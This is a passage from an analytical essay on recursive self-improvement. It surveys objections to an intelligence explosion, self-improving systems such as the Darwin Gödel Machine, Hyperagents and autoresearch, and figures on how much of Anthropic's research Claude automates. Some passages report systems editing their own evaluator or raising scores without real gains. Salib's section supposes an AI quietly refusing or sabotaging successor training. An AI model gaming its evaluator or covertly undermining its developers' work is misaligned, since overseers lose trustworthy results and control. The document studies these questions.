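Suppose the current version of a system scores 80 at chess and 40 at poker, and a new version scores 60 and 70. If both games count equally, the new version is better, with an average of 65 to the current version's 60. If chess counts three times as much as poker, the current version is better, by 70 to 62.5. Further testing cannot settle which weights are right. To judge whether a change made it better in general, a system would have to weigh every ability it might need, including some that nobody has thought of testing.

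Yampolskiy overstates the point when he says a trade-off is always present. If a programmer finds a way to produce exactly the same answers with half the computation, the new version may be better in some respects and worse in none. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require improvement at everything. Improving only at AI research is a narrower target, though even research involves many abilities that can conflict. The problem is more serious for premise 5, which requires the same methods to work on any human process.

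Another obstacle Yampolskiy lists is that a system becoming more intelligent must eventually test for intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem. He also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who pointed out that no higher part of the system evaluates the parts that make the top-level decisions. If those parts have a fault, it may affect every later change.

Small errors may also accumulate. A bug that does no visible harm can pass every test, and later versions may add others that interact with it. Yampolskiy compares this to the way mutations build up in living things, and suggests the errors could eventually impair the system's ability to judge its successors. Keeping old versions and testing against them would help only with faults the tests can detect.

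A system might also raise its score without improving. Yampolskiy describes cases in which a system changes itself in a way that harms it because the change earns a large reward. Similarly, a system that can edit its own evaluator could give itself full marks without doing better work. Keeping the evaluator outside the system's control would prevent this direct kind of cheating, but the system then couldn't improve the evaluator, which is one of the most important parts of the loop.

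His most sweeping argument is that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into one that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of the solution, so it could solve the problem after all. This is correct in a sense, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on how long solutions take. A student who can learn calculus by next year can already solve calculus problems in this sense, but would still benefit greatly from learning it.

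### The proposed introspection threshold

Yampolskiy also suggests that a system may be unable to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and as a system becomes more complex, the intelligence it needs to understand itself may grow faster than the intelligence it has. He adds that a complete model of the system would fill all its memory and would have to include a model of that model, and so on without end.

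A system can at least contain a complete description of itself. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own code. It stores a description of its other parts and uses this description twice, once as instructions for rebuilding those parts and once as text to copy. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could reproduce itself. He thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones.

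Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which they call introspection. An introspective program can simulate its own operation for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and modify its code accordingly. They prove several things about such programs:

- An introspective program can, in principle, turn itself into any other program and rewrite any part of its own code along the way.
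- A program that can make every possible edit to itself must contain a description of its whole working code and a way of using that description.
- No procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program meets a given standard of performance.

These results are weaker than they might sound. The proof that the program can turn into any other shows which changes are possible, but it does not show how to find good ones. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues have the program run through stored texts one after another, with an evaluator that accepts every change. This search could equally reach a brilliant successor or a useless one, and it would take far too long to be practical.

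The result about the need for a self-description assumes that the program is self-contained, so nobody supplies it with its own code. It also assumes that the program computes its own edits, rather than changing at random or being edited by someone else. Current AI agents often satisfy the second assumption but rarely the first. An agent can read its harness from a file, as Claude could with Bun, and a company can give it access to the training code for its successor.

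Such an agent also doesn't need to be capable of every possible edit. It might improve for years by changing its instructions and training new models, without ever having a full description of its own weights. Zhang and colleagues accept that outside help removes the need for self-description, but they don't consider a system that relies on such help fully autonomous. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense doesn't require that kind of autonomy.

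The impossibility result is also less restrictive in practice. It follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still check many particular ones. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by having their program evaluate only what happens within a fixed number of steps. A system could do the same, but it might miss faults that appear later.

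The threshold is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that systems below it must stop improving, and they have no scale for measuring how close a system is to it. They conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. The evidence for such self-knowledge is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to do so, while Song and colleagues studied 21 models and found no such advantage. These experiments help to judge whether a model can diagnose its own faults, but they don't show that a self-improvement loop with outside tests will fail.

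### Whether an AI would want a successor

If a program can rewrite any part of its code, it can also rewrite any rule or goal written there. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that only something outside the program's control can guarantee that such a rule stays in place. This is a problem for people who want a self-improving AI to remain safe, and it might also be a problem for the AI if it is trying to preserve its own goals.

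Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI may have reason not to improve itself. Standard accounts of AI risk hold that it will try to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater ability. Salib points out that people worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because it might not share their goals. An AI with its own goals would have the same reason to worry about a successor. Unless it knew how to make the successor keep its goals, it might prefer to stay as it is.

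Salib argues that an AI could not rely on reversing changes that altered its goals, because the altered version would want to keep its new goals. The AI might foresee such a change and stop in time, but he doubts it would unless it had learned to monitor the relevant parts of its own workings.

Salib said on Lawfare's podcast that recursive self-improvement is less dangerous if AIs become able to recognise its risks before they become able to improve themselves. If self-improvement comes first, an AI might build a successor without noticing the risks.

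*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib can accept that greater ability is useful and still say that the risk outweighs the benefit. Suppose an AI expects a successor to achieve ten times as much, but thinks there is a 95% chance that the successor will pursue something else. The AI would do better to keep doing the work itself. If the chance were 50%, creating the successor would be the better choice, provided that a successor with different goals merely contributed nothing. Creating it would look worse if such a successor got in the way.

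Salib's argument also applies more strongly to some changes than to others. Running the same program on faster chips seems unlikely to alter an AI's goals, and an AI could edit a checklist in its harness with little risk. Training a successor from scratch is much riskier. An AI that followed Salib's reasoning might therefore pursue recursive task optimisation while editing its harness still brought gains, and stop when further progress required new weights.

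An AI with a very simple goal might find it easier to pass that goal on to later versions of itself. Some AIs may not care whether later versions share their goals, and if several AIs can improve themselves, the ones that don't care will do so first. An AI that does care might still risk creating a version with different goals if it expected a rival to overtake it otherwise.

The biggest weakness in Salib's argument is that the AI may not be the one that decides. Companies decide when to train new models, and they already use AI systems to help train them. An AI that objected would have to refuse the work or do it badly without its developers noticing, and they could give the job to a different model. His argument is more relevant to an AI that has escaped human control, or to one that a company trusts to decide for itself.

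### Improvement without self-modification

Most of these problems come from imagining one system that examines, trusts and rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI research doesn't need such a system, because many specialised tools can improve one another.

Drexler thinks self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in this process. Researchers might build one as a product, but they wouldn't need it as part of the research. He compares this with ordinary software development, where a company can collect data from many copies of a program, use a separate system to develop a better version, test it and send out the upgrade without any copy having to modify itself.

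Drexler still takes an intelligence explosion seriously. He calls automated research the most direct path to one and thinks progress could become extremely fast. He believes the usual picture of a self-rewriting agent has made people complacent, because they assume nothing dramatic can happen until somebody builds one.

This answers several of the objections. Löb's theorem is no obstacle if no system has to prove itself trustworthy, and a system that designs a new model doesn't need to understand its own weights. A narrow tool for finding better chip layouts has no goals to protect from a successor, so Salib's argument doesn't apply to it. Drexler also suggests using separate AI systems to look for faults in new designs, which makes the designer's mistakes less likely to go unnoticed. If all the systems come from similar models, however, they may share blind spots.

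His prediction about how people would organise the work has been only partly right. Companies develop and test new models centrally, as he described, but people have also built agents that edit their own code. Such agents may be convenient even if research doesn't need them.

Under Drexler's approach, a person or system still has to judge whether a new training method is better, and the arithmetic of mistakenly accepted changes is the same whether a system changes itself or another system. Separating the work into tasks makes each part easier to test, but a better result on one part may not improve the whole research process.

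## Programs that have improved themselves

For more than forty years, researchers have built programs that change themselves, test the results and keep what works. These programs often improved a great deal at first, but most levelled off much sooner than the argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote one of the first self-improving programs, EURISKO, at Stanford University around 1980. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb, such as examining the extreme cases of an interesting idea. AM rediscovered prime numbers, but its later discoveries were mostly dull. Lenat decided that the rules worked better for the simple concepts AM started with than for the concepts it discovered, and that a better program would therefore have to find new rules as well.

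EURISKO stored its rules in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so a rule could edit other rules or itself. Each rule had a score for its worth, which rose when the rule led to something useful. In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game with a very long rulebook. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat regularly reviewed the results and discarded what looked worthless. Its fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships won. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and EURISKO won again.

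Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone, so it is hard to tell how far the program would have got without him. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO "ran out of steam", as a loop does when Yudkowsky's *k* is below 1. Lenat came to think that such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand.

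### A program that improves programs

EURISKO changed its rules in fairly mechanical ways, whereas a language model can suggest the kinds of change a programmer might try. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used GPT-4 for this. They started with a short program, the seed improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a program, so they ran the seed improver on its own code, then ran the result on itself, and so on:

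*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*u*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

*I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, and *L* is the language model, whose weights never change. The score *u* measures how good an improver is. The system calculates it by running the improver on other programs and averaging the scores of the resulting programs.

In the main experiment, those programs had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labelled examples, some of which were wrong. Each string's correct label depends on a hidden subset of its bits. Average accuracy rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

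| Task | Score with the seed improver | Score with the improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the distance between grids of text | 44% | 57% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 21% | 22% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21% | 75% |
| Dividing a network so as to cut the most links | 59% | 74% |
| The original puzzle with no wrong labels | 59% | 82% |

So the improver had become better at improving programs in general, at least for small problems whose answers a computer can score quickly. GPT-4 had mostly suggested familiar search methods, such as keeping the best few attempts and working on each. An improver that already uses such a method may gain little from adopting it again, like Yudkowsky's optimising compiler on its second pass.

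The loop also needed a good enough model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs improved performance by at least 3%, and average performance fell, as it did with Mixtral, a freely downloadable model. Each round replaces the previous improver, so one bad change can damage every later round. Zelikman and colleagues didn't regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same. They also didn't think its improvers were better than those experts write by hand.

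### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One way to limit the damage from a bad round is to keep the older versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, combined this idea with a coding agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but their system replaces his proofs with tests and a form of evolution. It starts with a single agent, a language model in a simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

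1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's own model examines the logs of its attempts at a set of test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the test problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

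Testing takes a lot of compute, so each new agent first attempts only ten problems. In the main experiment, promising agents went on to 60 and the best to 200.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, and the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes let later agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace one piece of text at a time, and make several attempts at a problem before a model chose the best one.

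The 50% score is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many tests rejected correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had already thought that training data probably included SWE-bench problems. But the first and last agents used the same model, so memorised answers cannot easily explain the difference in their scores. The score on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues thought less likely to appear in training data, also more than doubled. The harness therefore probably did improve, but the SWE-bench figures don't reliably show by how much.

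They also ran the system without some of its parts. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so the agents it edited could get better at coding but it could not. Progress was good in the early rounds and then tapered off quickly. This is some evidence that the recursion helped, but not that progress sped up. Agents that were better at coding also seem to have been better at improving agents.

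The other comparison had no archive, and each new agent replaced the last as long as it could still edit code. One bad change then made later improvements harder to find. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

The improvements carried over to other models and tests, but by very different amounts.

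| Where the agents ran | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer Claude 3.7 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 in the original harness but much better in the evolved one, so either the model or the harness can limit performance.

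The run stopped after 80 rounds because Zhang and colleagues had set that number in advance. It took about two weeks, with roughly one new agent every four hours, and they don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The best agent roughly matched the best openly available agent designed by people, but not the best commercial ones. The system could not change the model's weights, the tests or the rule for picking parents.

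### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine had an advantage because its test and its method of improvement both involved coding. *Hyperagents* points out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed procedure, written by people, to decide what each agent should try to improve.

A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. In Engelbart's terms, the task agent does A and the meta agent does B. When the meta agent edits itself, it also does C. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

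On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, without a procedure designed for coding. The researchers then ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks outside ordinary software work: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward functions that score a simulated four-legged robot during training. In a typical run, the best agent correctly predicted 71% of decisions on papers it had not seen before, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing program. On robotics, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the meta agent could not change, the typical scores were zero on papers and 0.21 on robotics.

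Some meta agents built themselves a record of past scores and a memory for conclusions without being asked. In one run, the memory included a note that version 55 predicted 63% of decisions correctly but rejected too many good papers. Version 66 overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent then wrote stricter rules for rejection. This is much like the procedure in the hospital example.

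To test whether such habits help elsewhere, the researchers moved hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They kept the meta agents fixed and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a better grader.

| Parts carried over from the first two tasks | Typical gain in grading accuracy (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
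| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the closest anyone has come to testing recursive task optimisation directly. A method of making improvements, which had itself improved while being used on two tasks, also worked on a third. Almost all of the benefit came from the method, and little from what the task agents had learned about papers or robots. In the same test, agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two tasks typically gained nothing.

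The zero in the first row makes the contrast look larger than it is. The original grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the first paper reviewer had the same fault. The experienced meta agents had therefore already solved this problem once, which may explain part of their advantage. It can't explain all of the advantage, because correctly formatted guesses would not reach 63% unless the grades were very unevenly distributed. A grading program designed by experts scored 67% on the same test.

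The advantage also shrank with time. In another experiment, hyperagents changed themselves over 200 rounds of work on the grading task. Those with experience of the earlier tasks reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. If improvements had compounded strongly, the advantage should have grown, at least until the scores approached the maximum.

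A hyperagent that started from the experts' grader, a better program, had less to gain: its accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. In another experiment, the researchers let the system rewrite the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. It produced more sophisticated rules and averaged 0.49 on the first two tasks, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

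According to *Hyperagents*, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the scoring never changed. The researchers counted rounds rather than compute, and later agents could use more compute in each round, so the results can't show whether later improvements took less compute to find.

These experiments give premise 5 modest support, because the same method of improvement worked in reviewing, robotics and mathematics. But each task had a score that a computer could calculate, and most human processes have no such score. The evidence for premise 3 is weaker, since the transferred meta agents found early improvements more easily but showed no lasting acceleration.

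### Improving the code that trains AI

Two other systems came closer to the loop Good had in mind by working on the code that trains models.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best correct versions go into a database that the models draw on for their next proposals.

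In his blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Philipp Schmid reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. A kernel is a small piece of code that a chip runs repeatedly. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes, so a Gemini model helped speed up the training of later ones.

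The faster kernel reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, according to Google DeepMind. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of that time. Faster training doesn't make the resulting model any better unless the company puts the savings to good use. For the loop to sustain itself, AlphaEvolve would have to find many more such gains, and people would have to keep choosing good targets and writing evaluators for them.

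Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model becomes better at predicting text it has not seen. The agent can edit only the file that contains the training code. A second file, which prepares the data and scores the model, stays fixed, and Karpathy writes the agent's instructions in a third.

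Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and it found about 20 lasting improvements in about 700 experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that these changes made a larger, though still fairly small, model train 11% faster. According to Schmid, the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Only about one experiment in 35 helped, and each successful change saved about half a per cent on average. An agent can do such work overnight, though a person would find it tedious.

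A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, dates this result to 14 March 2026. By then Karpathy had changed the instructions to suggest looking for ideas that other people had produced in the NanoGPT contest, which METR also used to test agents. The agent tried new components for the model as well as new settings, and some of them helped. Between late January and the agent's first run, people had cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, a larger reduction than the agent achieved in its two rounds.

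Autoresearch did not make itself better at finding improvements, because the small model was not doing the research. METR (2026) treats both AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotes about how much AI can speed up AI research. It suggests also looking at public challenges, such as the NanoGPT contest, that have a long record of human progress to compare agents against.

### Self-improving harnesses in 2026

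Much of the research in 2026 was on harnesses, partly because experiments with them need no training run. Most systems that modify harnesses work in a loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes. According to *RRSI* (2026), they usually choose the next harness by its score on the same tasks that prompted the changes.

Such a loop can bring large gains for little money. Schmid describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute working on a harness for the Kimi K3 model. The number of Terminal Bench tasks completed rose from 69 to 79 out of 89. The new code included checks for when the model was repeating itself and better handling of failed attempts. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that another system, HarnessX, gained 14.5% on average over 15 combinations of models and benchmarks.

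HarnessX also had a problem that matters for premise 5. On GAIA, a benchmark with many kinds of question, it made no progress until it kept separate versions of the harness for different tasks, after which it gained 13.6%. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) likewise finds that a search keeping only one version often stalls, because a change that fixes one group of tasks makes another group worse. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a harness that suits programming contests may fail at repairing a large software project. One method of improvement might therefore work on many processes, but it would produce a different way of working for each.

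*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that giving existing methods more test tasks did not consistently improve the final harness. Schmid also mentions HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark in which agents edit a harness and a separate system then tests it on hidden tasks. Over 111 runs, the results varied sharply with the model and the task.

The agents are also poor at predicting what their changes will do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites a system whose agent predicts which tasks each change will fix and which it will break. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, which is much better than chance, but only 12% of the predicted failures did, about twice what chance would give. An agent that predicts this poorly has to test nearly every change, and the testing limits how fast it can improve.

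Building a good agent from scratch seems harder still. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents an isolated computer, a way of scoring their work and a time limit. Each had to write a new agent that would do well on hidden tests in five fields. The new agents rarely matched human-designed ones, and most of the few that did came from leading commercial models. Lu and colleagues propose the challenge as an indirect measure of recursive self-improvement, but it covers only one round, since the new agent doesn't build another.

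### Why the gains flatten

Every one of these systems relied on a score that people had defined. Such a score provides outside feedback, and Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, cite research showing that language models often get worse at a problem when they revise their reasoning without any. But in several experiments, some versions raised the score without doing the task any better.

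A fixed test can hold a system back in the long run, because an agent that already solves every problem in it cannot tell whether its next change helps. Schmid therefore argues that a system is recursive only if it also makes its own tests harder, without being able to cheat on them. He knows of no public system that does this. His standard is stricter than the usual one, which only requires a system to get better at improving itself, but a loop that ran for long enough would eventually have to meet it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described by Zhang and colleagues, moves toward this standard by letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

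The hyperagents' scores in grading, however, levelled off at around 0.64, well below the maximum of 1, so they didn't stop improving because they had reached full marks. The fixed model is a likelier cause. A harness can help a model use the abilities it has, by giving it a memory or a second attempt, but once the harness does this well, further changes may add little. Nobody has tested this explanation against the others by continuing a stalled run with a better model to see whether the improvements resume.

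### Testing the sceptics' claim

El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He added that every experiment had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people still decided what a system could change, how it made changes and how it scored them.

The claim about one or two cycles was already wrong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine, published that May, had run for 80 rounds and reached a new best score after round 56. The claim that people decide how a system makes changes has also weakened, because hyperagents rewrite that procedure themselves. El Louadi also wrote that no leading model had produced a new architecture that its creators had not supplied. Autoresearch made some useful changes to a model's architecture, but these were small additions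 that drew on other people's work, far from the kind of breakthrough he meant.

His main claim still holds. *Hyperagents* provides the best evidence against it but states that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In every experiment, people chose the tasks and the scoring, and wherever the loop ran long enough to tell, progress levelled off or depended on new human suggestions. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview from June 2026, also calls the potential for recursive self-improvement distant.

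It is less clear that this record counts against an intelligence explosion, as El Louadi thinks it does. He stresses that sixty years have passed since Good's paper, but language models have been able to edit their own harnesses usefully for only about three of those years. Nearly all the experiments also kept the model's weights fixed. HarnessX, a partial exception, gained a further 4.7% when it trained the model along with the harness. Ord predicted that a fixed model redesigning its own harness would run out of gains, and so far he looks right. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a loop in which each generation of AI trains a better model.

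## Whether faster tasks make whole processes faster

The hyperagents experiments modestly supported premise 5, that the same methods of improvement work on any human process. But a better score on one task helps a laboratory, hospital or factory only if the whole process improves. By late 2026, AI companies had automated much of their own programming and many other firms had adopted AI, so there is some evidence on whether whole processes improve.

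### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. In their model, AI research can therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows at an ordinary pace.

When AI algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, AI's broader capabilities accelerate too only if the benefit of each doubling in algorithmic efficiency shrinks more slowly than the time it takes. Suppose researchers double efficiency in 12 months, then again in 9 months, and again in a little under 7. The first doubling also makes AI 20% better at other work, such as running a factory, but the second adds only 10% and the third 5%. Broad capabilities then grow by 1.5% a month during the first doubling, 1.1% during the second and 0.7% during the third. If the second and third doublings had added 18% and 16% instead,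 the monthly rate would have risen to 1.9% and then 2.2%.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while broad capabilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

They admit that the division is a strong simplification. AI can easily check work in many parts of mathematics and most programming, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, though very unevenly. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and help chemists find new materials while making slow progress in messier fields.

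A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that optimises only its test scores and discovers an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples while in use. Such models could learn unfamiliar jobs much more easily.

### How much of its research Anthropic has automated

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's part in AI research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

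Anthropic says that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a project that used to take 1,000 lines now takes 4,000, eight times as much code completes only twice as many projects. Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

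Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the code figure still implies a large gain. He finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He says some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality may be too generous, since many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only about as good by mid-2026.

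Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The 52-fold speed-up is for the small training program, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. The comparison with earlier models and with a person is more informative. In a year, Claude went from roughly matching a skilled researcher to greatly outperforming one at a task where it could time every attempt.

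In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above.

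None of the work was at level 5, at which AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is a prototype, and Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. It is also self-reported, and it measures who does the work rather than how long it takes. If Claude completes a task in an hour and the result then waits two days for a supervisor, the task counts as AI-led but may be no faster than before.

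### Choosing what to research

Carrying out an experiment is easier to automate than deciding which experiment to run. To test this kind of judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

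But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often correct a researcher's mistake, but if it chose every step, it might make more mistakes than it corrected.

In another experiment, Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and how to score it.

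The agents nearly solved the problem as scored, but made less progress on the one Anthropic cares about, because their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company uses in its products. Human researchers' results could also fail to transfer, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the humans' methods would have transferred better.

Cunningham and colleagues find a similar pattern in AI companies' reports on their own models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

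### How much faster the research has become

In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to the company as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

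By October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated the gain at about twelve times in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered them without much thought and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys by changing the framing, asking more people and offering more precise answer choices.

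Anthropic's official estimates were much lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. In September, it reported in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

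METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine the question, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

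METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI made progress between 1.7 and 1.8 times as fast. This central estimate of AI's contribution is slightly below a doubling, so it conflicts less with the Opus 5.5 system card than the headline figure does.

| What increased | Multiple | Source |
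|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it | 52 | Anthropic |
| Staff productivity, by their own estimate in October 2026 | 12 | The Indian Express |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 | Anthropic |
| Research staff's output, by their own estimate in March 2026 | 4 | Anthropic |
| Pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks | 2 | thezvi, quoting METR |

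The figures have different dates and starting points, so one can't calculate the effect of bottlenecks from them. But by Amdahl's law, if AI makes 57% of a project eight times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only twice as fast.

Code review is already one such bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than the company's engineers can review it. An automated reviewer helps, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

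### How far to trust METR's estimate

METR provides the best available evidence that AI speeds up a whole research process, because its team are outsiders with access to internal data. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just finding what they hoped to find.

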